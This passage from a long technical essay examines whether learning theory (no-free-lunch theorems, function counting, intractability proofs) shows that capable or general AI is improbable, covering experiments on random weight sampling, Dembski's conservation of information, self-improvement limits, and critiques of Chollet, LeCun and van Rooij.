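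The amount of data also does not fully explain the earlier disagreement. One of Yang and colleagues' spiral tasks had only 40 training points, close to Peleg and Hein's maximum of 32, and typical settings still did better than SGD. The two groups also selected networks differently. Guess-and-check accepts any network that gets the training examples right, however narrowly. Yang and colleagues instead compared networks at equal loss, and a very low loss requires confident answers as well as correct ones. No experiment has yet varied these conditions separately.

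The effect of width also differed between the studies. Random choice improved slightly with width in nearly all of Pakman and colleagues' tests but not in Peleg and Hein's. Whether random choice or gradient descent does better, and by how much, therefore depends on the network, the task and the training method. In all these experiments, random choice did much better than a uniform prior over functions would allow.

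### How much of the starting bias survives training

Random choice relies only on the preference for certain functions that networks have before training. Gradient descent starts from random weights with the same preference and then changes those weights, so it could keep, strengthen or replace the preference. In May 2026, Das and colleagues examined one part of this, the scale of the starting weights. Its effect on accuracy persisted under SGD with very small steps but not under a well-tuned version of SGD.

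A model with just two weights, a and b, that predicts y as a × b × x shows how the starting weights affect where gradient descent ends. Each step changes a by some multiple of b, and b by the same multiple of a, so a² − b² stays constant when the steps are extremely small. Suppose the correct value of a × b is 1. Training that starts from a = 3 and b = 0 ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33, while training that starts from a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1. Both results fit the data perfectly, and more training does not bring them closer together. They also compute the same function in this model, but in a large network different end points can give different answers on new data.

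Fitting the data does not by itself remove the influence of the starting scale. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, reduces that influence by also shrinking a² − b². The noise from random batches does the same much more weakly, and its effect builds up with the square of the step size divided by the batch size. Training for longer therefore did not help in Das and colleagues' experiments. They estimate that going from 300 to 5,000 passes raised the accumulated effect of the noise only from 0.0007 to 0.012. With larger steps and smaller batches, it reached 4.7, and the variation in accuracy across starting scales fell from 22.8 percentage points to 9.7. With moderate steps and enough weight decay, the variation fell to 0.3 points. Adam removes the influence of the starting scale faster because it does not preserve a² − b² even approximately.

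Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from training rather than from the network's starting state. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they varied only the scale of the starting weights. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard range and so largely cancels the scale of the weights. Networks with small and large starting weights therefore compute much the same variety of functions before training, and training could erase the effect of the scale without erasing the initial preference for simple functions.

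Nobody has directly measured how much of that preference survives, but the comparison with random choice gives indirect evidence. With 600 MNIST examples, the starting preference alone raises the base network's accuracy from 10% to 75.0%, and gradient descent reaches 88.5%. The architecture would therefore be enough for most of the improvement if gradient descent contributed nothing of its own, although gradient descent may not gain its first 65 points in the same way.

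### How far this is from frontier training

The largest network for which Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes has 151,862 weights, each limited to two values, and was trained on at most 600 small greyscale images. Yang and colleagues reached about a million continuous weights, but on an artificial task with two input numbers. A frontier language model may have a trillion weights and be trained on trillions of fragments of text. No existing method could estimate its density of states, and Pakman and colleagues' longest run already took nearly four weeks on a far smaller network.

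A language model pretrained on text also falls outside these comparisons, which cover only networks that fit their training data exactly. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so the model cannot predict every next word correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their theorem to networks that make some training errors, but the number of examples it requires then grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e, where e is the gap between the network's error and the best possible error. For a gap of one percentage point, the factor is 10,000 instead of 100.

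Later stages of training start from weights that already contain most of what the model has learned, so a fair comparison would draw from weights near the pretrained ones rather than uniformly from all possible weights. The polymer experiment comes closest to this, because Yang and colleagues kept the pretrained part of the network fixed and sampled only the last layers. None of the studies covers reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and is rewarded for results instead of being given correct answers.

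All of these experiments measure accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they cannot settle the debate about scheming.

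## Whether capability gain resembles a single random draw

Guess-and-check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen training examples because each draw ignores the ones before it. The argument that capability gain is improbable because capable models are rare treats AI development the same way, as one draw or a series of independent draws. But the time it takes to find something rare depends on both how rare it is and how much the searcher learns from failures.

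### Finding a 100-bit string

Suppose that exactly one string of 100 bits is useful. A single random guess finds it with probability 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31.

A searcher can find a hidden 100-bit string in at most 101 trials if each trial returns the number of correct bits. The searcher tries any string, then changes each bit in turn, keeping the changes that raise the number and undoing the others. If each trial returns only success or failure, a searcher who never repeats a string needs about 2^99 trials on average, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion trials a second.

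When each trial returns the number of correct bits, changing one bit reveals its correct value and halves the number of strings that could still be the target. If trials return only success or failure, each failure rules out just one string, although the target is equally rare in both cases.

The search does not need a careful plan. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, analyse a searcher that flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change only if it helps. Starting with all L bits wrong, it needs L × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/L) flips on average, or about 519 for 100 bits. They also point out that if each trial shows which bits are right, two trials are enough for a string of any length. Gradient descent gets roughly this kind of feedback, because the gradient gives a direction for every parameter. But the directions are reliable only for a small step,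 because the best change to one parameter depends on the others.

Coarser feedback can also be enough. Suppose the 100 bits form ten blocks of ten, and each trial returns the number of blocks that are entirely correct. A searcher who works on one block at a time needs at most 10,231 trials. With two blocks of 50 bits, the maximum is about 2^51 trials, which would take 26 days at a billion trials a second. The difficulty depends mainly on the largest number of bits the searcher has to get right before the feedback improves.

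### The no-free-lunch theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart of the theorem about supervised learning. In their framework, a problem is a function f that gives each of finitely many candidates one of finitely many values, such as a score. A search method tries candidates one after another, can take all earlier values into account, and never tries the same candidate twice. Let d be the sequence of values that method a finds in m trials. Then the sum over all problems

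Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every method. On average over all possible problems, climbing towards better scores therefore works no better than climbing towards worse ones or choosing candidates blindly.

Häggström (2005) gives a short proof in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*. Under a uniform prior over functions, the values already seen provide no evidence about the rest, so it makes no difference which candidate the method tries next. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

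The no-free-lunch theorem does not need every possible function, only a set that is **closed under permutation**. This means that rearranging the values of any function in the set among the candidates always produces another function in the set. *Two Broad Classes of Functions...* (Streeter, 2003) reports the exact condition, which Schumacher proved. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

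In a two-bit version of the search, the possible strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the score counts correct bits, the target scores 2, the opposite string scores 0 and the other two score 1. This gives four possible functions, one for each target. But these scores can be arranged among the strings in 12 ways, and in the other eight, the strings that score 2 and 0 differ in only one bit. A method that relies on the score tries the opposite string after a 0 and a string one bit away after a 1. The table compares the average number of trials that this method and a method that tries the strings in a fixed order need to find the string that scores 2.

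| Problems | Method that relies on the score | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 in which the score counts correct bits | 2 | 2.5 |
| The other 8 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| All 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 101-trial search is consistent with the theorem for the same reason. The 2^100 functions that count correct bits are not closed under permutation, because swapping a high score with a low one gives a function that does not count correct bits for any target. The success-or-failure functions are closed, because rearranging one only moves the success to another string. The theorem therefore applies to them, and no method can average fewer than about 2^99 trials.

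Streeter argues that the functions people actually optimise do not meet the condition. For candidates described by 500 bytes and scores of 4 bytes, a full table of scores would take 2^4005 bits, while a real scoring program takes perhaps tens of megabytes. He proves that the set of all functions with programs up to a given length is not closed under permutation if some function in it has more rearrangements than there are programs of that length. This implies that some methods do better than others on the set, but it does not show how much better.

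A short description also doesn't make a function easy to search. Each success-or-failure function can be described by a short program and the 100 bits of its target, yet searching it is infeasible. The difficulty depends on whether the values of the candidates already tried are evidence about the others. Streeter proves that the no-free-lunch result holds exactly when, after any observations, all untried candidates have the same probability distribution over values.

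### Conservation of information

Advocates of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of design by an intelligent agent, have used such counts to make the most detailed case against gains by search. One of them, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, applied the no-free-lunch theorems to evolution in a 2002 book. Häggström estimates that there are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome. Blind search would almost certainly never find one that produces a large animal, and by the theorems no other method does better on average. Dembski concluded that natural selection could succeed only if the necessary information was already present in the process or in the fitness landscape, which assigns a level of reproductive success to each sequence. According to Häggström, Dembski calls this the displacement problem and considers intelligence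 the only known source of such information.

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later proposed a measure of how much help a search receives. If blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted search with probability q, the "active information" is log2(q/p) bits. In their example, a lock has five wheels and 100,000 combinations, so eight blind tries open it with probability 0.00008. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so eight tries succeed with probability 0.00256. This is 32 times as likely, so the active information is 5 bits. The 101-trial search for a 100-bit string has 93.3 bits, because 101 blind trials would succeed with probability 101/2^100.

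Dembski and Marks accept that evolutionary algorithms work well on many problems. They think this is consistent with the theorem because programmers build knowledge of the problem into the search. They conclude that it is wrong to say such algorithms create new information. Their 2010 paper, *The Search for a Search*, examines where this assistance comes from.

By definition, any search that succeeds more often than blind search has positive active information, but the measure does not identify where that information comes from. In the 100-bit example, the same instructions find any of the 2^100 possible targets, so they contain no information about which one is correct. They rely only on the assumption that the scores count correct bits, and the scores supply the information about the target during the search. A programmer may have written the scoring rule, but scores can also come from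 a measurement or from whether an organism survives.

### The Famine of Forte

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves a limit on how many problems can favour any one method. Each problem pairs a target set, containing k of the N candidates, with a finite string of information that the method can consult, such as a table of scores or a training set. Blind search hits the target with probability p = k/N on each trial. Any fixed method achieves an average success probability of q or more per trial on at most a fraction p/q of all problems.

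Once the information string is fixed, the method distributes its trials over the candidates independently of the target. Its success probability, averaged over all targets with k members, is therefore p. At most a share p/q of these targets can give it a success probability of at least q, because a larger share would raise the average above p.

A method that finds a 100-bit string within 101 trials succeeds in at least one of them, so q is at least 1/101. At most a fraction 101 × 2^-100 (about 8 × 10^-29) of all pairs of target and information are this favourable. The pairs in which the scores count the correct bits of the actual target all belong to this fraction. Nearly all the others combine a target with information unrelated to it. Montañez notes that in many natural settings the target and the information are tightly coupled, for example when the target is defined as every candidate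 that scores above some threshold.

Montañez also stresses that the limit holds whichever problems are common in the real world. This is correct, but it means the limit restricts the share of possible problems that are favourable, not the probability of meeting one.

A second inequality in the paper shows what success requires:

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / −log2 p.

I is the number of bits that the information string provides about the target, and D measures how far the distribution of targets is from uniform. For a single, uniformly drawn 100-bit target, D is zero and the denominator is 100. With 10 bits of information about the target, the success probability per trial is at most 11%. With 100 bits, the inequality sets no limit. A target's rarity therefore restricts a search only to the extent that the search lacks information about the target.

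### Replies to the argument from evolution

Häggström objects that a uniform distribution over fitness landscapes bears no resemblance to the real one. Under it, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence, and given the human mutation rate, everyone would be dead. In reality, most such changes have no detectable effect. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering, and this allows a search by small steps to make progress. SE Gyges gives the example of the proteins behind red and green colour vision, which are about 96% similar. Either would be very hard to produce from scratch but is fairly easy to produce from the other.

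Dembski's argument implies that a clustered landscape itself requires a designer. Häggström replies that there is no reason to expect natural laws to produce a uniformly random landscape, since uniform distributions are seldom good models of physical or biological systems. He attributes clustering to the tendency of similar causes to have similar effects. He does not claim that clustering guarantees success, because a search by small steps can get stuck on a low peak. But an argument that natural selection must fail has to start from a realistic landscape.

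According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert has also said that Dembski misapplies the theorems, and described his treatment of them as "written in jello". Häggström attributes to Wolpert another objection, that the theorems do not cover species that evolve together. Häggström does not find this convincing, because he thinks it would be easy to prove a version that does cover them. In his view, that version would be just as irrelevant to biology. Wolpert and Macready later proved that some methods are better on average over all problems in certain kinds of self-play, where candidates compete and the aim is to produce a champion, but biological evolution has no such aim.

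Part of Dembski and Marks's position still holds after these replies. A search that does much better than chance must suit its problem, and the structure that makes this possible must have a source. Wolpert and Macready express a method's expected performance as a measure of how well it aligns with the distribution of problems.

Much of the match between AI models and their tasks has a known source. Developers train models on data that contain regularities, choose tasks on which they can measure success, and use network designs that did well in earlier experiments. Achieving this match takes data, computing power and failed attempts. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that some such match is necessary, but not that it is improbable.

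### Parities and encryption

Feedback is uninformative in some learning problems. A parity function picks out some of the features and answers "yes" if an odd number of them hold. With 100 features there are 2^100 parities, and any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. A searcher who guesses a parity and measures its accuracy therefore gets 50% for every wrong guess, even one that is wrong about a single feature. As in the success-or-failure search, the searcher learns only whether the guess was right.

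Gradient descent has almost the same difficulty. For any fixed function with outputs between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation is no larger than about 2^-50, or 10^-15. For yes/no targets, the gradient depends on the target only through correlations of this kind, so at a typical setting of the weights, the gradient is practically the same whichever parity is correct. Parities of a few features are much easier to learn, since there are only 161,700 ways to choose three features out of 100.

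The examples can contain enough information to identify the rule. Each correctly labelled example gives one equation about which features count, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 110 random examples, the equations have a single solution more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer can find it almost instantly by elimination. But elimination fails if a few per cent of the labels are wrong. Methods that average over many examples tolerate such errors, but Michael Kearns proved in 1993 that no method that relies only on approximate averages of the data can learn parities efficiently.

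Encryption is designed to make feedback uninformative. The standard cipher AES scrambles a message with a key that can be 128 bits long. Changing one bit of the key changes about half of the output bits, so decrypting with a key that has 127 correct bits produces the same kind of gibberish as using a random key. An attacker who tries one key after another needs about 2^127 attempts on average. No one has proved AES secure, but people trust it because attempts to break it have failed.

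For a given key, the cipher has a very short description, consisting of the key and a program of a few kilobytes. A simplicity bias would therefore give the cipher a far higher probability than a typical function, but this doesn't help a learner with no practical way to find the cipher. Ordinary text is different, because a model that has learned only some spelling or grammar already makes better predictions than one that has learned nothing.

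### Theorems about self-improving systems

François Chollet has used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors. More recent formal work sets out conditions under which self-improvement can fail.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that can change its own design, including the family of functions from which it chooses. They find that the learner keeps a standard worst-case guarantee if and only if the union of all the families it could reach by modifying itself has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. The guarantee is that a sufficient number of examples will probably bring the learner close to the best function in its family, whatever the distribution of the data.

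One example is a learner that classifies numbers with polynomials and raises the degree whenever its own measure of usefulness improves. The guarantee holds if the degree is capped. Otherwise the learner may eventually be able to fit any set of labels, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will do well on new cases.

Wang and colleagues propose two checks to prevent this. The learner accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the learner within a fixed family of limited capacity. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best function in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

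The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, which does not fit a system that gathers its own data. Without the guarantee, the learner does badly on some distribution, but not necessarily on the one it faces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts, and they do not claim that improvement is impossible. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can compute only finitely many functions, so its dimension is at most 1.6 × 10^13. This is finite, as the theorem requires, but so large that the guarantee is of little use without an enormous amount of data.

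Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains its successor on its own output. If the model produces outputs with distribution Q and the successor has distribution R, the successor's expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of Q, does not depend on the successor R. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With finite samples, the copies tend to get worse. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last one, a standard measure of diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N per generation, on average. With 1,000 samples per generation, an average of about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

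These results apply to a closed loop, in which nothing outside the model distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. Zenil and colleagues point out that the rules of a game, a proof checker or the measured speed of a program can provide this distinction, even if the model generates all of its own training examples. The outside influence can also shrink over time. If generation t, starting from t = 0, takes a share 1/(t + 2) of its distribution from a fixed outside source, the initial difference from that source eventually disappears, but if the share is 1/(t + 2)², half of the difference remains.

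The title of their paper also claims that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". They define this broadly as building and testing explicit rules, programs or other mechanisms, and include neural networks that do this. They write that frontier systems already include such methods. Their mathematics therefore rules out improvement by pure self-imitation, but it sets no limit on systems that test their own proposals.

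### The trend in measured capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen fairly steadily over several years as developers have released new models.

If each new model were a uniform draw from the behaviour space, practically every model would score no better than chance, and the index would not rise. A more generous hypothesis is that each model is an independent draw from some fixed distribution of abilities, which may include very high ones. Whatever the distribution, each of the first n models is then equally likely to be the best, so the nth model sets a record with probability 1/n (ignoring ties). If developers released the same number of models every year, the expected number of new records would be about 0.7 in the second year, 0.4 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. This decline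 does not fit a best score that keeps rising at a steady or increasing rate. The number of models released each year has varied, but a search in which developers build on earlier results explains the rise more naturally.

An observation is evidence about how developers arrive at new models only if some accounts of that process make it more probable than others do. The accounts predict different scores on the index, so the scores can be evidence for one account over another. The number of functions in a behaviour space is the same whether AI progress is fast, slow or at a standstill, so it isn't evidence for any of them.

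The trend is also limited as evidence because it combines the effects of computing power, data and algorithms, and progress in any of these could stop. Benchmarks exist mainly for tasks whose answers people can score, and developers can often get useful feedback on those tasks during training. A forecaster who extends the trend to other kinds of work needs a separate reason to think that developers can recognise partial success there.

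## Arguments that learning theory rules out general or human-like AI

Several researchers have used theorems about learning to argue that "general intelligence" is a confused name for a research goal or, more strongly, that nobody will build a human-like machine in the next few decades, or ever. Most of the mathematics is sound. The disputes are about the step that replaces the problems people and machines actually face with a uniform or arbitrary distribution.

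### Chollet and the intelligence explosion

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He wrote that we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem, because no algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

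In the no-free-lunch theorem, the phrase "across all possible problems" refers to a uniform average over those problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts that no method can be expected to beat guessing if every sequence of events is equally likely, but argues that the real world is not like that and that some predictors work in many more of its situations than others.

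His example compares rules for predicting a coin of unknown bias. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts its prediction to the tosses seen so far. A third rule always gives 50%. The table shows how many bits of log loss each rule adds over 1,000 tosses, on average, compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

| Coin | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Always 50% heads |
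|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 73% of the time | 0 | 4 | 159 |
| Lands heads 7% of the time | 1,423 | 5 | 634 |
| Fair | 172 | 4 | 0 |

The 73% rule is perfect for one kind of coin and very bad for others, while Laplace's rule is never more than ten bits behind for any bias. The last row corresponds to the uniform prior over sequences, because a fair coin makes every sequence equally likely. Laplace's rule needs four extra bits in that row because it learns from past flips, which doesn't help predict a fair coin.

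Yudkowsky extends this ordering to more general predictors. A person can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule only converges to a probability of one third for heads. Solomonoff's incomputable method would do well wherever a fairly short program generates the data. None of these predictors is best on every sequence, but each works in a wider range of realistic environments than the last. Likewise, people did not evolve to walk on the Moon, but they can do so because it shares many regularities with the Earth.

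The theorem also doesn't support the step from "no general intelligence" to "no intelligence explosion". A system could keep getting better at the problems our world contains even if every improvement made it worse at patternless ones. Yudkowsky claims to have shown only that this argument against an explosion fails, not that an explosion will happen.

Chollet had other arguments that don't use the theorem. He pointed out that children who grow up without human culture do not develop ordinary human abilities, which suggests that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without records of human games, and far surpassed human players. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weaker evidence about tasks without a reliable score. The computer scientist Boaz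 Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, but he thinks scientific progress is accelerating because people use each new tool to build better ones.

### Counting what a brain can see

In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

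LeCun supports his claim by counting functions. He treats the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either active or inactive. A visual task with a yes/no answer is then a function of a million bits, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. He assumes that a brain's connections can be described in at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain can compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these functions. Since 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030, that is a negligible fraction of the total.

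The count is correct, as is the similar one for a language model with a trillion parameters. But every physical system would fail the same test. Even a brain with 10^80 bits, about one for every atom in the observable universe, could compute only a negligible share of the functions. The share therefore doesn't capture what people mean when they call a human more general than a worm.

In an earlier interview on the AI Podcast (*Yann LeCun*), LeCun gave a better example of specialisation. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex mainly connects points that are close together, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart.

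The scrambled-vision example does not depend on a uniform prior. Describing the new order of the fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, while a typical function of a million bits takes about 10^301,030 bits, so scrambled vision is still a highly structured task. A learner that does not rely on the particular assumption about the world that human vision uses could manage it, for instance by measuring which fibres tend to be active together and working out which ones belong side by side.

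Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He calls a system general if its architecture would in theory let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

A system that can run any program may still be unable to learn every pattern. A person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any program's instructions, but by Putnam's argument every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however much data it receives. Hassabis's claim is therefore too strong if it means that one method can discover every computable pattern from observations alone. It is more plausible if "learning" includes receiving suitable instructions. He also offers evidence that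 does not depend on Turing machines: human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about existing systems than about the word "general". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it, though later that year he considered AGI possible within five years, according to The Decoder (2026). LeCun also wants to build very capable machines. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as preferring the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" for systems that learn how the world works, remember and plan. His doubts about language models concern what he thinks they lack, and do not depend on an argument about the number of possible functions.

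### Specialists and generalists

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which uses the no-free-lunch theorem to recommend a different goal for AI research. The paper proposes aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do, and measuring progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. It uses the theorem to object to certain definitions of AGI, not to argue that superhuman AI is out of reach.

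They infer from the no-free-lunch theorem that no single algorithm works best for every problem, and that a definition demanding strong performance on every computable task is therefore not feasible. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.

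This second argument also relies on a kind of uniform distribution, in which effort is spread over all possible tasks and learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose that two tasks each need 200 units of separate effort, plus 600 units to learn things useful for both. Two specialists would need 1,600 units, while one system that does both would need 1,000. With only 800 units available, a single specialist would still beat a system that attempted both tasks. The better design therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap and how much effort is available.

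Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete for the same parameters. One of their examples of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also count it as specialisation when a large model sends each query to a specialised subset of its parameters. But if one system can contain both a specialist in proteins and a specialist in laundry, the theorem gives no reason to build two systems instead of one, and the choice depends on engineering and cost.

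### Generality relative to a range of tasks

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. On this view, a benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's own mix of tasks, not generality as such.

Most of the paper's argument for this definition does not depend on the uniform average. A system that does well on one task and badly on another will look general or useless depending on which task the distribution concentrates on. Its lowest average score over all possible distributions is its score on its worst task. The same is true of any skill, since a good driver drives well on some roads but not on every conceivable surface. These results are a reason to ask which tasks a claim of generality covers.

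Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. The proof adds a task at which the system fails. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 99% of tasks to count as general, and it succeeds on 99.9%. Replacing 2% of the distribution with a task it always fails lowers its success rate to 97.9%, so it no longer qualifies. But changing less than 0.9% of the distribution cannot push it below 99%. Only a system exactly at the threshold is sensitive to arbitrarily small changes, so the theorem is weaker than the claim.

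Another of the paper's results concerns transfer from practice tasks to new ones. The system's average score on n practice tasks differs from its average score on new tasks, in expectation, by at most

√(2I/n),

where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it practised. Majumdar presents this as a limit on transfer, but it limits only the gap between the two scores. When I is small, the practice score is a reliable guide to the score on new tasks, and both can be high. Majumdar does not deny that AI systems are becoming more capable, and none of these theorems restricts how capable they can become on the tasks people care about.

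### The AI-by-Learning theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger argument that creating human-like or human-level minds by machine learning is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable, roughly, if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that large cases are impractical to solve. They conclude that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

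They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of situations and behaviours. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of a fixed number of bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might display in situation s. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits for which

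Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The extra term ε(n) can be very small, but it must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program is non-negligible.

This is a very low bar. Suppose the behaviour is choosing one word out of 50,000, and people might choose any of 100 of them. A random guess is acceptable 0.2% of the time, so a program that gave an acceptable word 1.2% of the time would beat chance by one percentage point.

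The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a source of examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, along with a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of at most k bits is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

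The task is to decide which case holds, and this is NP-hard even though the cases are so far apart. Van Rooij and colleagues derive the hardness from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara. An efficient method for solving an NP-hard problem would yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
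2. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and run M on the examples several times.
3. Test each program that M produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If this program clearly does better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will probably find, at least once, a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program short enough to qualify can beat chance by more than a negligible amount. For example, with n = 100, ε(n) = 1/n and δ = 1/2, the test in step 3 has to distinguish an accuracy of 51% from one of at most 50.1%. Half a million fresh examples are enough to do that with less than a one in 100 million chance of error. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts the problem's hardness. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist,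 and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers, who have worse data and aim higher than Ingenia, should face an even harder problem. They conclude that existing systems must be wrong in "exponentially many situations", and that if these systems look human-like, the tests were not rigorous enough. They apply the same argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because combining the pieces efficiently would amount to solving the intractable problem.

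### Human data and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the equivalent of step 2. The original problem requires M to work on data about human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with human behaviour. M could succeed on human data and fail on these examples, so there is no contradiction.

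The proof works if M has to succeed on every distribution of the data, and Guerzhoy notes that this requirement appears in the appendix to the original paper. But AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, so the result would no longer be specifically about human-like AI. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these functions can't be learned in practice (Guerzhoy cites a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant).

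Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out learning that is known to be possible. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels of ImageNet photographs". The same steps would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. A defender could reply that success with photographs of one size is little evidence of how the difficulty grows with size. Guerzhoy's second example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, avoids this reply because the task is easy for pictures of any size.

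Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because they gave Ingenia every advantage. Guerzhoy objects that they may also have made the problem harder, since Ingenia's method must work for distributions that never occur in human life.

A possible defence of the proof is that its data are not completely arbitrary. The proof considers only distributions from which a computer can generate examples efficiently, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied that this restriction matters. It excludes typical functions from a large behaviour space, because no computer could evaluate them. But it still allows ciphers and text that no person would write, so it doesn't single out human behaviour.

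Another way to repair the proof would be to find unlearnable behaviour within the human data. For example, people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, predicting the encrypted message may be impossible, but that is not an interesting test of human-likeness. Most complicated algorithms people carry out probably also exist as computer code, from which a model could learn them.

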